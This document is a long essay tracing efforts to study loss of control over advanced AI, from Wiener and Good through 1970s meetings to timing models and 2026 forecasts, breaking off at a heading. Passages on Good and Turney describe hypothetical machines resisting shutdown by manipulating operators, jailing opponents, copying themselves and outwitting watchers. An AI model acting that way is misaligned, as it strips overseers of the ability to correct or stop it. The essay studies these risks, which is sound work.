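# How Scientific and Professional Bodies Have Prepared for Loss of Control over AI

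## The question and its first statements, 1959 to 1991

The control problem is the question of how people can direct, correct and stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is more capable than they are. Scientists have written about it since the 1950s, and a few wanted an organisation to study it before anyone could build such a system. Professional societies, AI companies and the United Nations have since taken up the subject, though their powers differ widely.

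The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a simple example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsaleable stock may have bankrupted the business. Nobody intends any harm and the factory works as programmed, but the owner's instruction does not account for whether anyone will buy the bottles.

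Misuse is a different danger, in which a person wants the harm and the AI system does what that person asks. Restricting access and punishing offenders can help, but neither would have saved the factory owner, who had every right to run the machines and meant no harm.

Two other terms that come up often are alignment and control. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers and users intend. In the factory example, an aligned program would aim for bottles sold rather than bottles made. The owner would have control if they could see the stock piling up and halt the line. Each makes up for gaps in the other, so a system that nobody can correct has to be aligned on the first attempt.

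The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for any situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Other definitions are narrower, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreement among those in use on whether the loss must be permanent or whether the system must be cleverer than people. They proposed three degrees: deviations that are easy to contain, "bounded" losses that people can contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control, which is irreversible and as severe as human extinction. The UN panel's wording covers all three, so a claim that loss of control "has happened" can refer to a deviation that was easy to contain.

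### Who could study it

Several kinds of organisation could study how to control a machine before it exists. They differ mostly in whom they can require to act.

| Kind of body | Who works in it | Powers and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Professional society | Members of one field, such as AI researchers or engineers | Holds meetings, publishes, appoints study groups and writes codes of conduct; has no hold over non-members or over most employers |
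| National academy | Elected scientists who advise a government | Produces studies that carry the standing of its members; the government may ignore them |
| Scientific panel | Experts whom governments or an international body appoint | Assesses evidence for governments; does not make policy |
| Standards body | Technical experts, many of them from industry | Writes detailed requirements; these are voluntary unless a law or a contract adopts them |
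| Government institute | State-employed scientists | Does research and tests systems with public money; can compel a company only where a law provides for it |
| Company | The people who build the systems | Can delay, change or stop its own systems; profits from releasing them |
| Independent nonprofit | Staff who live on grants and donations | Chooses its own subjects; needs donors, and often needs companies to grant access |

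A scientific panel has the most delicate position of these. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. A panel that fails to balance these needs loses its authority, which is its only source of influence.

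Legislators can also make companies responsible for handling loss of control. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must identify, respond to and report.

People have disagreed throughout about whether to study control before the systems exist, when nobody knows how they will work, or to wait until there is something to examine. They have also disagreed about which scientific or professional body should lead the study. The early writers said a good deal about timing and much less about leadership.

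### Wiener's lecture to the AAAS

Others had imagined machines taking over before Wiener. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), begins in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who wanted every machine destroyed. It also includes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. Wiener added an explanation of how control fails, which applied to machines that already existed.

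Norbert Wiener was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. On 27 December 1959 he lectured in Chicago to a committee on science in the promotion of human welfare. The committee belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a society for scientists of all fields. The association's journal, *Science*, printed an adapted version of the lecture in May 1960.

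Wiener disputed what he took to be a common belief, that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His evidence was checkers programs that learned. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews the record of past games to work out which weights go best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat their programmers. The programmer had chosen the factors, but the program derived the winning weights from past games, and the programmer no longer had an effective understanding of many of the steps behind a move.

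Wiener granted that people can eventually understand any machine they build. But the machine acts faster than they come to understand it, so their criticism may arrive long after the task is finished. An off switch does not solve this, because whoever holds it must know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up because his muscles, though sound, send back no information about the position of his body. His conclusion describes what is now called the alignment problem: if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want, and not just a showy likeness of it.

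This argument is strong because it requires only that a machine be fast, not that it be superintelligent, meaning far better than people at all intellectual work. The bottle factory is a weak illustration, since six months is long enough for someone to check the warehouse. Wiener's example of nuclear war is better. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day program the decision to launch. Such a machine could not be trained on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring of those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. A launch would be fast and irreversible, and the fault would lie in a goal that had looked reasonable on paper.

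Wiener's requests were modest. He wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, and scientists to use their imagination to examine where new powers might lead. He remarked that science develops so slowly compared with a human life that a single scientist can see only a small part of the process. That seems like a reason to set up an institution that outlasts its members, but Wiener did not draw that conclusion, and the printed article contains no request to the committee that had invited him.

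### Good's three proposals

Wiener wrote about fast machines that people designed. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, considered what would happen once machines took over the designing too. Muehlhauser traces the idea to a 1959 paper, in which Good already advised that the important thing would be to give such machines the aim of serving human beings.

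Good set out the route more fully in 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster than any science had before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

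In the same chapter, Good wrote that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict with one another. He showed little concern about conflict between machines and people. If America and Russia built the first two, he wrote, the machines would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, which he called a possible route to world government. But if the machines merged on their own initiative, the two governments would seem to have already lost control of them. Good did not explain how the United Nations would direct a machine more intelligent than its delegates.

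*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the paper that later writers know best. Good used "ultraintelligent" for what people now call superintelligent, meaning able to far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the resulting rapid rise in machine ability an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

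Good's claim depends on that condition, which is strange because the makers would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They would have to trust its advice before they had any independent means of checking it. Good complained that hardly anyone raised the point outside science fiction, but he did not develop it either. After a few pages on the value of such machines, he moved on to meaning, memory and the brain.

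I. J. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he did not ask anyone to slow down. He put the machine's value at perhaps a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, though he admitted he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the machine before 2000, probably as a very large artificial neural network that learned partly from reward and punishment. He was wrong about the date, but his description of the method has proved much more accurate.

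A call for an association to deal with the dangers came only in 1970, in Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. In the passages Muehlhauser quotes, Good reasoned that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the effects would be so large, for good or ill, that it was not too soon to consider them. He hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the implications and the safeguards by 1980.

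Good also answered readers who thought it enough to be ready to cut the power. The machine could recommend who should operate it and that they be paid well, and it could choose older men who did not fear for their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed, and eventually have them imprisoned. Wiener's operator fails to press the switch because the information comes too late, whereas Good's has the information but does not want to press it. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they do that of politicians.

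The proposal, as Muehlhauser quotes it, includes a purpose and a date but no founder, membership or budget. His timeline, which runs to 1993, lists no such association, but it covers ideas rather than organisations, so it might omit one that existed.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

The response of AI researchers themselves is better documented. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses archives to reconstruct a meeting of ten men in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy. Most were AI researchers from universities and industry. Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, a close friend of Good's from Bletchley Park, organised the meeting. The Rockefeller Foundation provided the money and the villa after almost two years of correspondence. The reading list included Good's 1965 paper.

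In a questionnaire, Michie asked the participants when, on a scale from five to fifty years, machines would approach the intelligence of an adult human, and whether the risk of an eventual "take-over" was significant. The group's written outline of topics from 1972 included loss of control "through inability to understand complex systems", cut-throat international competition, and the use of AI by political megalomaniacs. The group suggested research on programs that could understand other programs as a response to loss of control, and considered state monitoring of access to large databases to address misuse.

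They then put the matter off, all signing a conclusion that called for more time for machine intelligence to develop and committed nobody to further work. John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, held that it was "too early to speculate", although he was also predicting that AI would help people understand the consequences of their policies.

Powell considers it disingenuous of the researchers to plead that it was too early. She points to their faith in their own work and their worry about money. A government-backed review by the mathematician James Lighthill, submitted in 1972, was about to turn British funding away from research like Michie's. While that review was under way, the plan of the meeting changed from a list of threats to a balance of threats and benefits. The timing is consistent with the review having influenced the change, but Powell offers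 this only as a possibility. The researchers' position also has some merit. Their list of risks has aged well, but technical safeguards for the programs of 1972 might not have, because, as Powell also notes, neural networks later displaced the methods they were working on.

Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker and the only member from outside the field, advised against it and saw little support for it among the others. Michie tried to arrange a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough money or participants. The villa's director had thought that the first meeting badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie seems to have come to a similar view, since he invited a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams to the second. His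 effort, which depended on his own persistence, was the closest anyone in the field is known to have come in that decade to Good's association.

### Turney's survey of methods

Good had wanted the safeguards discussed by 1980. In 1991, Peter Turney, a machine-learning researcher at Canada's National Research Council, reviewed the available methods of control in *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines*, a short article for the magazine of the Canadian AI society.

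Some of the methods try to shape the machine's goals. Designers could give it goals in harmony with human ones, but it may be too complex for them to understand well enough to do so. They could build in the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm humans and require it to obey them, but the machine would still have to decide who counts as human, and might count itself. They could also train it with rewards. Turney thought this more efficient than punishment, because steering a machine towards one option out of a hundred takes one reward or ninety-nine punishments. He worried that the machine would come to resent its trainers, as an addict might resent a dealer, and that trainers much less intelligent than the machine would be in a precarious position. Programming the machine to feel love, fear or empathy also had problems.

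Other methods restrain the machine from outside. People could threaten to destroy it if it disobeyed, but something would have to watch it, and it could outwit a human or a simple program. The watcher would have to be another superintelligent machine, which Turney likened to trusting wolves to keep each other off the sheep. A disobedient machine might also copy itself to other computers before anyone could carry out the threat. Legal limits on intelligence, or a rule requiring the machine's memory to be erased after every job, would give it a reason to evade them.

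Turney found no method he could recommend without reservation. Six of his ten references are novels or short stories, which suggests how little technical work there was to survey. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI as a threat to human existence, also describes most thinking on alignment before 2000 as extremely speculative.

He still maintained that his deliberations were "not as premature as they might seem". He cited Homer, a program that two other researchers had described the year before. Homer understood some English, made plans and steered a simulated submarine, and it would shoot a mine or a shark but not a person. This is weak evidence for his suggestion that superintelligent machines might not be far off, since Homer could do little harm in its small simulated world. Homer does show that working researchers had begun to build a rule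 about harming people into a program and test it, which nobody at Villa Serbelloni had proposed to do.

Turney asked his fellow researchers to start thinking about the problems. He worked for a government research body and was writing in a professional society's magazine, but he did not ask either institution to act. The main society of AI researchers, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008, seventeen years after his article and thirty-eight after Good's proposal.

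## The arguments for and against starting early

The group at Villa Serbelloni judged in 1972 that it was too early to study the control of intelligent machines, and Turney judged in 1991 that it was not. Neither had a general account of when it is worth preparing for a distant danger. Writers on technology policy developed one, and writers on existential risk (risks that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects) later did too.

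### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know what the harm is and be able to change the technology. Collingridge thought they seldom meet both conditions at once. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) gives his best-known wording: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow.

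Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everyone knows the effects, but so many other technologies have grown up around the car that changing it means changing them too.

People who want to wait can point to how little anyone knew in 1908, and people who want to start early can point to how expensive it is to change anything now. For AI, much depends on how bad it is to be late. In Collingridge's account, late reform is usually expensive but still possible. After a strict loss of control, as Stix and colleagues define it, nobody would be able to make the changes at all.

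Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, rather than seek better forecasts. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his proposals for dealing with it, which include keeping several technical options open and reducing the dogmatism of experts.

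Croy objects that the advice gives developers no way to decide how much money to spend on correctability. In 1908 nobody could have judged what it was worth to monitor cars for air pollution, because nobody knew how much pollution there would be. If early prediction were as hopeless as Collingridge believed, developers would have no reason to prefer the correctable design to one picked at random. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new, but people could forecast its effects much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. Croy concludes that when people know only a little, they should pursue several approaches and make sure some are easy to reverse.

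Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is a serious but surmountable obstacle. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Industrial democracies did well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants, and with civil aviation and nuclear power, where competent organisations run the equipment and can build in several layers of protection. They had more trouble when the mechanism of harm was itself new, when the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or when the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined capability. Advanced AI plausibly fits all three of these descriptions.

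Even the successes came late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, and effective regulation then took decades. According to the article, this counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Anyone who proposes to let AI develop first and regulate it later needs a similar assurance.

### Ord's five effects

Collingridge wrote about acting early or late as if the action would be the same either way. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguished between kinds of work and asked which ones benefit from an early start.

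One effect, which Ord calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to reduce it. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. It may turn out that AI was not the main danger, that self-improvement was not the critical part of AI, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Nobody could blame this person for not foreseeing this, but the same work would have been more useful later.

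Four other effects favour starting early, including course setting and self-improvement. Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, which saves more the sooner it happens. Ord gives the example of a movement that trains many specialists in one risk when it needs people with general skills. Self-improvement means making lasting gains in ability, such as earning a degree, gaining political influence, or making an organisation less likely to fall apart.

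Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. Money in the stock market might buy twice as much work in two or three decades, and Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people early on could well yield a hundred hours. He added that a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse. The last effect is serial depth, which means that some work has stages that must be done in order, as the ninth storey of a skyscraper must be built before the tenth. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the examples he knew from business needed a head start of a couple of years at most. Cryptographers preparing for quantum computers use a more precise version, Mosca's inequality, which compares the time that protection takes with the time that remains.

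Ord concluded that early effort should go mostly into building resources such as money, influence, skills and supporters, which people can later apply to whatever the problem turns out to be. He thought most direct work on a specific danger should come later, but early enough to complete each of its stages. He found it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. Both figures are guesses, not based on any calculation.

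He did allow for some early technical research. It can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect and so attract other researchers, and help a movement raise money, which is hard if the movement stays abstract for too long. In each case the research is useful because of its effect on direction or growth. By this reasoning, Good's association of 1970 was a better idea for its time than a detailed safeguard would have been, and Turney's survey was useful mainly as a way to interest his colleagues.

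The advice depended on when human-level AI was expected. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among leading AI researchers, the median was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years, long enough for capacity to grow and for nearsightedness to be a serious problem.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

A median of 2040 leaves room for a much earlier arrival, and a movement that takes thirty years to build cannot help with a danger that comes in fifteen. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk, took up this weakness in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He pointed out that many people would have time to work on a danger that came late, but only those already aware of the problem could work on one that came early.

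He asked whether a little extra work would do more good on the problem of "AI soon" or "AI later". "AI soon" means that people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and "AI later" means that they first have to do so in the 50 years after that.

Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the calculation allows for anything from ten researcher-years to a million. If each tenfold increase in total work within that range is about equally likely to bring the solution, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work. Going from 100 researcher-years to 101 therefore raises the chance of success about ten times as much as going from 1,000 to 1,001. In general, the benefit of one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/r, where r is the total work that people will do on the problem before they need the answer.

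Two more quantities complete the direct-value model. The probability of having to face the problem is p, and n is the relevance of work done now, which allows for Ord's nearsightedness. The value v of an extra unit of work is then proportional to p × n / r. With S for "soon" and L for "later", dividing one value by the other gives:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last term is the other way up because the more work a problem will get in total, the less one extra unit adds.

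This model treats future work as fixed, whatever anyone does today. Cotton-Barratt knew that this was wrong, since early work attracts people and money, so he built a growth model on the opposite assumption. Here all work breeds more work, and the total on each problem grows exponentially until people need the answer. If people have done an amount h so far, one extra unit raises that amount by the fraction 1/h. Exponential growth preserves the fraction, so the total is still 1/h higher at the deadline, whenever that comes. Because returns are logarithmic, a given percentage increase adds the same chance of success to a large field as to a small one. Both the deadline and the final total therefore drop out:

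v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Cotton-Barratt then collected estimates of the terms from researchers at his institute.

| Term | What it compares | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Chance that AI comes soon, against later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of present work to each problem | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work each problem will have received by its deadline | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
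| h(L)/h(S) | Work people have already done on each problem | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3, so extra work on AI that arrives soon is worth about three times as much as extra work on AI that arrives later, even though early arrival is much less likely. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, so work on AI that arrives later is about 1.5 times as valuable.

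The models differ mainly in how they account for crowding. In the direct-value model, the later problem will have had ten times as much work by its deadline, so a contribution made today ends up as a small part of the total. In the growth model, a contribution made today grows along with the field and keeps its share, so its value depends on how small the field is at the start. The respondents thought that the "soon" field was only three times smaller than the field for the later problem.

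Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The inputs are weak because they came from a handful of colleagues, who discussed only the first term before answering. Putting the lowest estimate of every term into the direct-value model gives about 0.12, and the highest gives 153. These extremes may combine different respondents' answers, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's numbers to another's could reverse the conclusion. The results also depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. He cautiously concluded that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value and that people might be neglecting the early scenario.

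He also suggested a reason for the neglect. If someone rightly gives early arrival a 1 per cent chance, the worry will still look baseless in hindsight 99 times out of 100. Few people will spend twenty years of their life working on a risk with those odds.

### What the forecasts of 2026 change

A median of 0.22 for the first term implies an 18 per cent chance that human-level AI will arrive in the first twenty years, given that it arrives within seventy. The growth model also supports working on AI soon if that chance is above 25 per cent.

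Current forecasts are well past that point. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* that Legg, another of the company's founders, had provisionally estimated the chance at 65 per cent. Even if all of Legg's remaining 35 per cent fell in the later period, the first term would be about 1.9. The direct-value model would then give about 28 and the growth model about 5.6.

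Both men work for a company that sells AI, and "Minimal AGI" may be a lower bar than the human-level system in the models. Ord's forecast is more cautious. His essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. He gave the same date in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, though he could not rule out arrival within nine months. A median of 2038 still puts more than half of the probability within the next twenty years, so the first term is above 1, and the two models give more than 15 and more than 3.

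Ord's median is almost the same as the survey date he used in 2014. The survey date was 26 years away then, and his median is 12 years away now, so there is less time to build capacity before direct work has to begin.

The other terms must have changed too, and nobody seems to have collected new estimates. Ord sees many more calls for work aimed at very early arrival than for work aimed at late arrival. If the "soon" field is now the larger, h(L)/h(S) has fallen from 3 to below 1, and the growth model could again favour the later problem. The direct-value model's result would be harder to overturn, because the other terms would have to fall a lot to offset the larger first term.

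### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who was chief scientist of the Chinese web company Baidu, made the most quoted objection to starting early. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* (2015), he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Settlers there might face a crisis hundreds of years from now, he argued, but working on it today would not be productive.

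Ng's remark is partly about how distant the danger was and partly about how to work on it. He said of evil AI that "I don't know how to productively work on that", and he had grounds for saying so. Ng wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. A program that sorts labelled photographs offers little to someone studying how a machine might resist correction. Work on evil AI would also take attention from nearer problems. Fortune (2016) reported that Ng expected robots to take people's jobs, a problem that people could already study.

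His argument that the danger is distant has become less convincing. Even in 2015 he said that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away but that he did not know, so he could not rule out decades. Ord compares officials who reason this way to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as before because experts also find it credible that it will not erupt.

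*Big bang, low bar* (2023) takes its title from the underlying principle that the greater the potential damage, the less likely a risk has to be before people should take it seriously. The principle needs some limit, because otherwise a person could justify taking any risk seriously, however unlikely, by imagining a large enough catastrophe. It also establishes only that a risk deserves attention, so Ng could accept it and still ask what anyone should do about the risk now.

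The comparison with Mars also fails because overpopulation builds up over generations, and settlers could track it as it happened. Good's intelligence explosion would come without such warning. In *Holden Karnofsky's four part playbook for dealing with AI*, Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and favours preparation, acknowledges that much of the case for planning in advance rests on the theory that things could move much faster than anyone expects. If AI improved slowly and visibly, people could fix many of its faults as they appeared.

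Like Ng, Ord doubted that specific research was worth much in 2014. But Ord wanted people to build up the capacity to work on the problem later, while Ng wanted to work on something else. At a technology conference in San Francisco in 2016, Ng said that he did not object to other people starting committees on the subject, but that he did not want to be on one.

### Preparing for the wrong machine

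Even if Ng is wrong about how distant the problem is, early researchers could waste their time by studying a kind of machine that nobody ends up building, as the group at Villa Serbelloni might have done. Ord notes in *Broad Timelines* that transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years earlier. He expects that the core technology could change again in another nine years.

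A change in AI design can change the problem researchers need to solve, as well as the tools they have for solving it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) contrasts current models, which learn first from human writing and gain a deep understanding of human values from it, with a system that learns from scratch to win strategy games. It would seem much harder to give the game-playing system human goals. Someone who prepared for such a system in 2015 would have been studying a different problem from the one current models pose.

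Part of the reply is that some arguments hold however the AI is designed. Wiener drew his argument about speed from checkers programs, and it applies equally well to neural networks. Good's argument applies to any machine that can design machines. But engineers cannot learn from either argument what to build, so the two are better grounds for setting up an institution than for choosing its research programme.

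Cotton-Barratt suggested separate research efforts for different scenarios. People who prepare for early arrival can assume that the AI will resemble present systems and try to solve that case, while others work on more general questions. Croy's several approaches are a similar strategy. Forethought observes that direct work on early scenarios also builds a research community, which can move to other problems if AI takes longer.

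Capacity also has a weakness, because outsiders can hardly tell whether it is any good. They can judge a programme of specific research by whether it produces a safeguard, but they can't tell from an organisation's money, members and influence what it has prepared for, if anything.

### Berger's six features

The last objection concerns the record of such efforts in general. Alexander Berger, then at GiveWell, talked to Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied AI risk, about what made preparations for AI look unpromising to him. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, drew six features from the conversation:

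- Novelty: the predicted event is unlike the problems that people have seen before.
- Low scientific concern: highly qualified and credible scientists are not very worried.
- Complex prediction: the forecast is complicated, more so than the basic physics of climate change.
- Narrow solution: the response helps only against the predicted danger, and adds little basic research or general capacity that would be worth having without it.
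- Little feedback: people make one attempt, and cannot improve it through repeated trials.
- Early action: work begins 15 years or more before the predicted event.

Each of these takes away something successful projects usually have, such as experience, expert support or the chance to learn from mistakes. An effort with all six would need unusual luck to succeed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lends some support to the first, since it found that regulators had more trouble with dangers that worked in a new way.

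AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) points out in reply that few successful efforts seem to have these features, but that this may be because such efforts tend to fail or because hardly anyone makes them. Only a tendency to fail would be a reason for pessimism. The early history of AI does not show which explanation is right. Good's association apparently never existed, so it is not a failure of early action. Michie's second conference could count as a failed effort or as one that never began. By 2017, AI Impacts had found only four fairly good examples, all about nuclear weapons and one of them a novel by H. G. Wells. That is far too few to estimate a success rate.

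The shortage of past successes is also partly a result of how Grace defined the category. Grace chose the features on the list because they arguably make preparation for AI look especially unlikely to succeed. The more closely a category fits one case, the fewer other cases it will contain.

Some of the features are choices rather than facts about AI. Ord's advice to build up money, skills and influence avoids the narrow solution, because these remain useful if the forecast proves wrong. Collingridge's advice to take small, reversible steps addresses low feedback, because people learn from each step. The low level of scientific concern is a reason for caution about the forecast, but *Big bang, low bar* argues that a danger of this size is worth investigating even when most experts are calm. The complexity of the prediction is a harder problem to answer, because each extra step in a forecast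 can go wrong. The best reply is to rely on the simplest version of the argument, which is still Wiener's.

Other features have weakened with time. Researchers can now get feedback by testing the systems they worry about, and governments have a scientific panel that writes about loss of control. If Hassabis is right about the date, it is too late for anyone to act fifteen years ahead. These changes help people who start now, but do not show that starting in 2015 was a good choice.

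Berger's position has changed. He now runs Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he told Smith in 2026 that the world was seeing exactly what his colleagues had predicted many years before. He also said that some AI safety organisations clearly would not exist without philanthropic money. Although Berger heads an interested party, his remarks are decent evidence that early forecasts were sound and that early money built capacity. They do not show whether that capacity reduces the danger.

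### Planning without a date

Ord's 2014 essay gave different advice for the early and later decades, which is hard to follow when nobody knows which period they are in. In *Broad Timelines* he argues that people should plan for the whole range of forecasts instead of choosing between short and long ones. His own 80 per cent interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100.

The well-known forecasters are less certain than their headline dates suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading proponent of early dates, thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is among those who expect slower progress.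 His median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. A long forecast used to be one that predicted no sign of AGI in the next thirty years.

Ord argues that waiting for the uncertainty to clear will not work, because it probably will not clear until the event is imminent, and by then only crude responses will be possible. He recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge by devoting somewhat more of their effort to early arrival than its probability alone would justify, since the world would be least prepared for it.

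Ord does not want everyone to drop long projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for the chance that transformative AI arrives early. Ten years ago, he did not know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners whom governments want to consult. This is a fair example of growth, but Ord chose it with hindsight, and fields that came to nothing do not appear in such essays.

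Forethought's research note on who should prepare for which date considers three scenarios, in which AI systems are doing all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People often say that effort counts for most in the earliest scenario, because fewer people are working on it and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. But according to the note, later dates allow more time for resources to grow and for people to understand the problem. The note also considers how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, which Cotton-Barratt's models leave out. Preventing a takeover is worth less if another disaster is likely to follow.

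The note's two contributors each made rough estimates of this last factor. Both put the value of the future highest if the date is 2035, one by 29 per cent over 2027 and the other by 54 per cent. The earliest date scores lower mainly because a sudden transition could leave a few people with extreme power, and the latest mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. If the dates were equally likely, planning for 2027 would therefore make sense only if a person could reduce the risk of takeover by about 30 to 50 per cent more with that date than with 2035. The contributors trust the general point more than the numbers, and say they might easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

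They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably clear that threshold, because skilled people would be the scarce resource if little time were left. Funders probably don't clear it, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until new organisations exist and new staff have trained. A professional society whose members can already test AI systems is in much the same position as the researchers. A foundation deciding whether to endow a new institute has more reason to plan for 2035.

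## Physicists and the atomic bomb, 1934 to 1945

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, foresaw nuclear weapons eleven years before anyone built one, and people who want early work on AI sometimes cite him as a model. He tried a secret patent, a pact among physicists to withhold their results, a letter to President Roosevelt, and finally appeals against dropping the bomb on Japanese cities. The first three are among the four examples that AI Impacts found for Berger's six features, but because Szilard was behind all three, they are closer to one case than to three.

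### A patent without a mechanism

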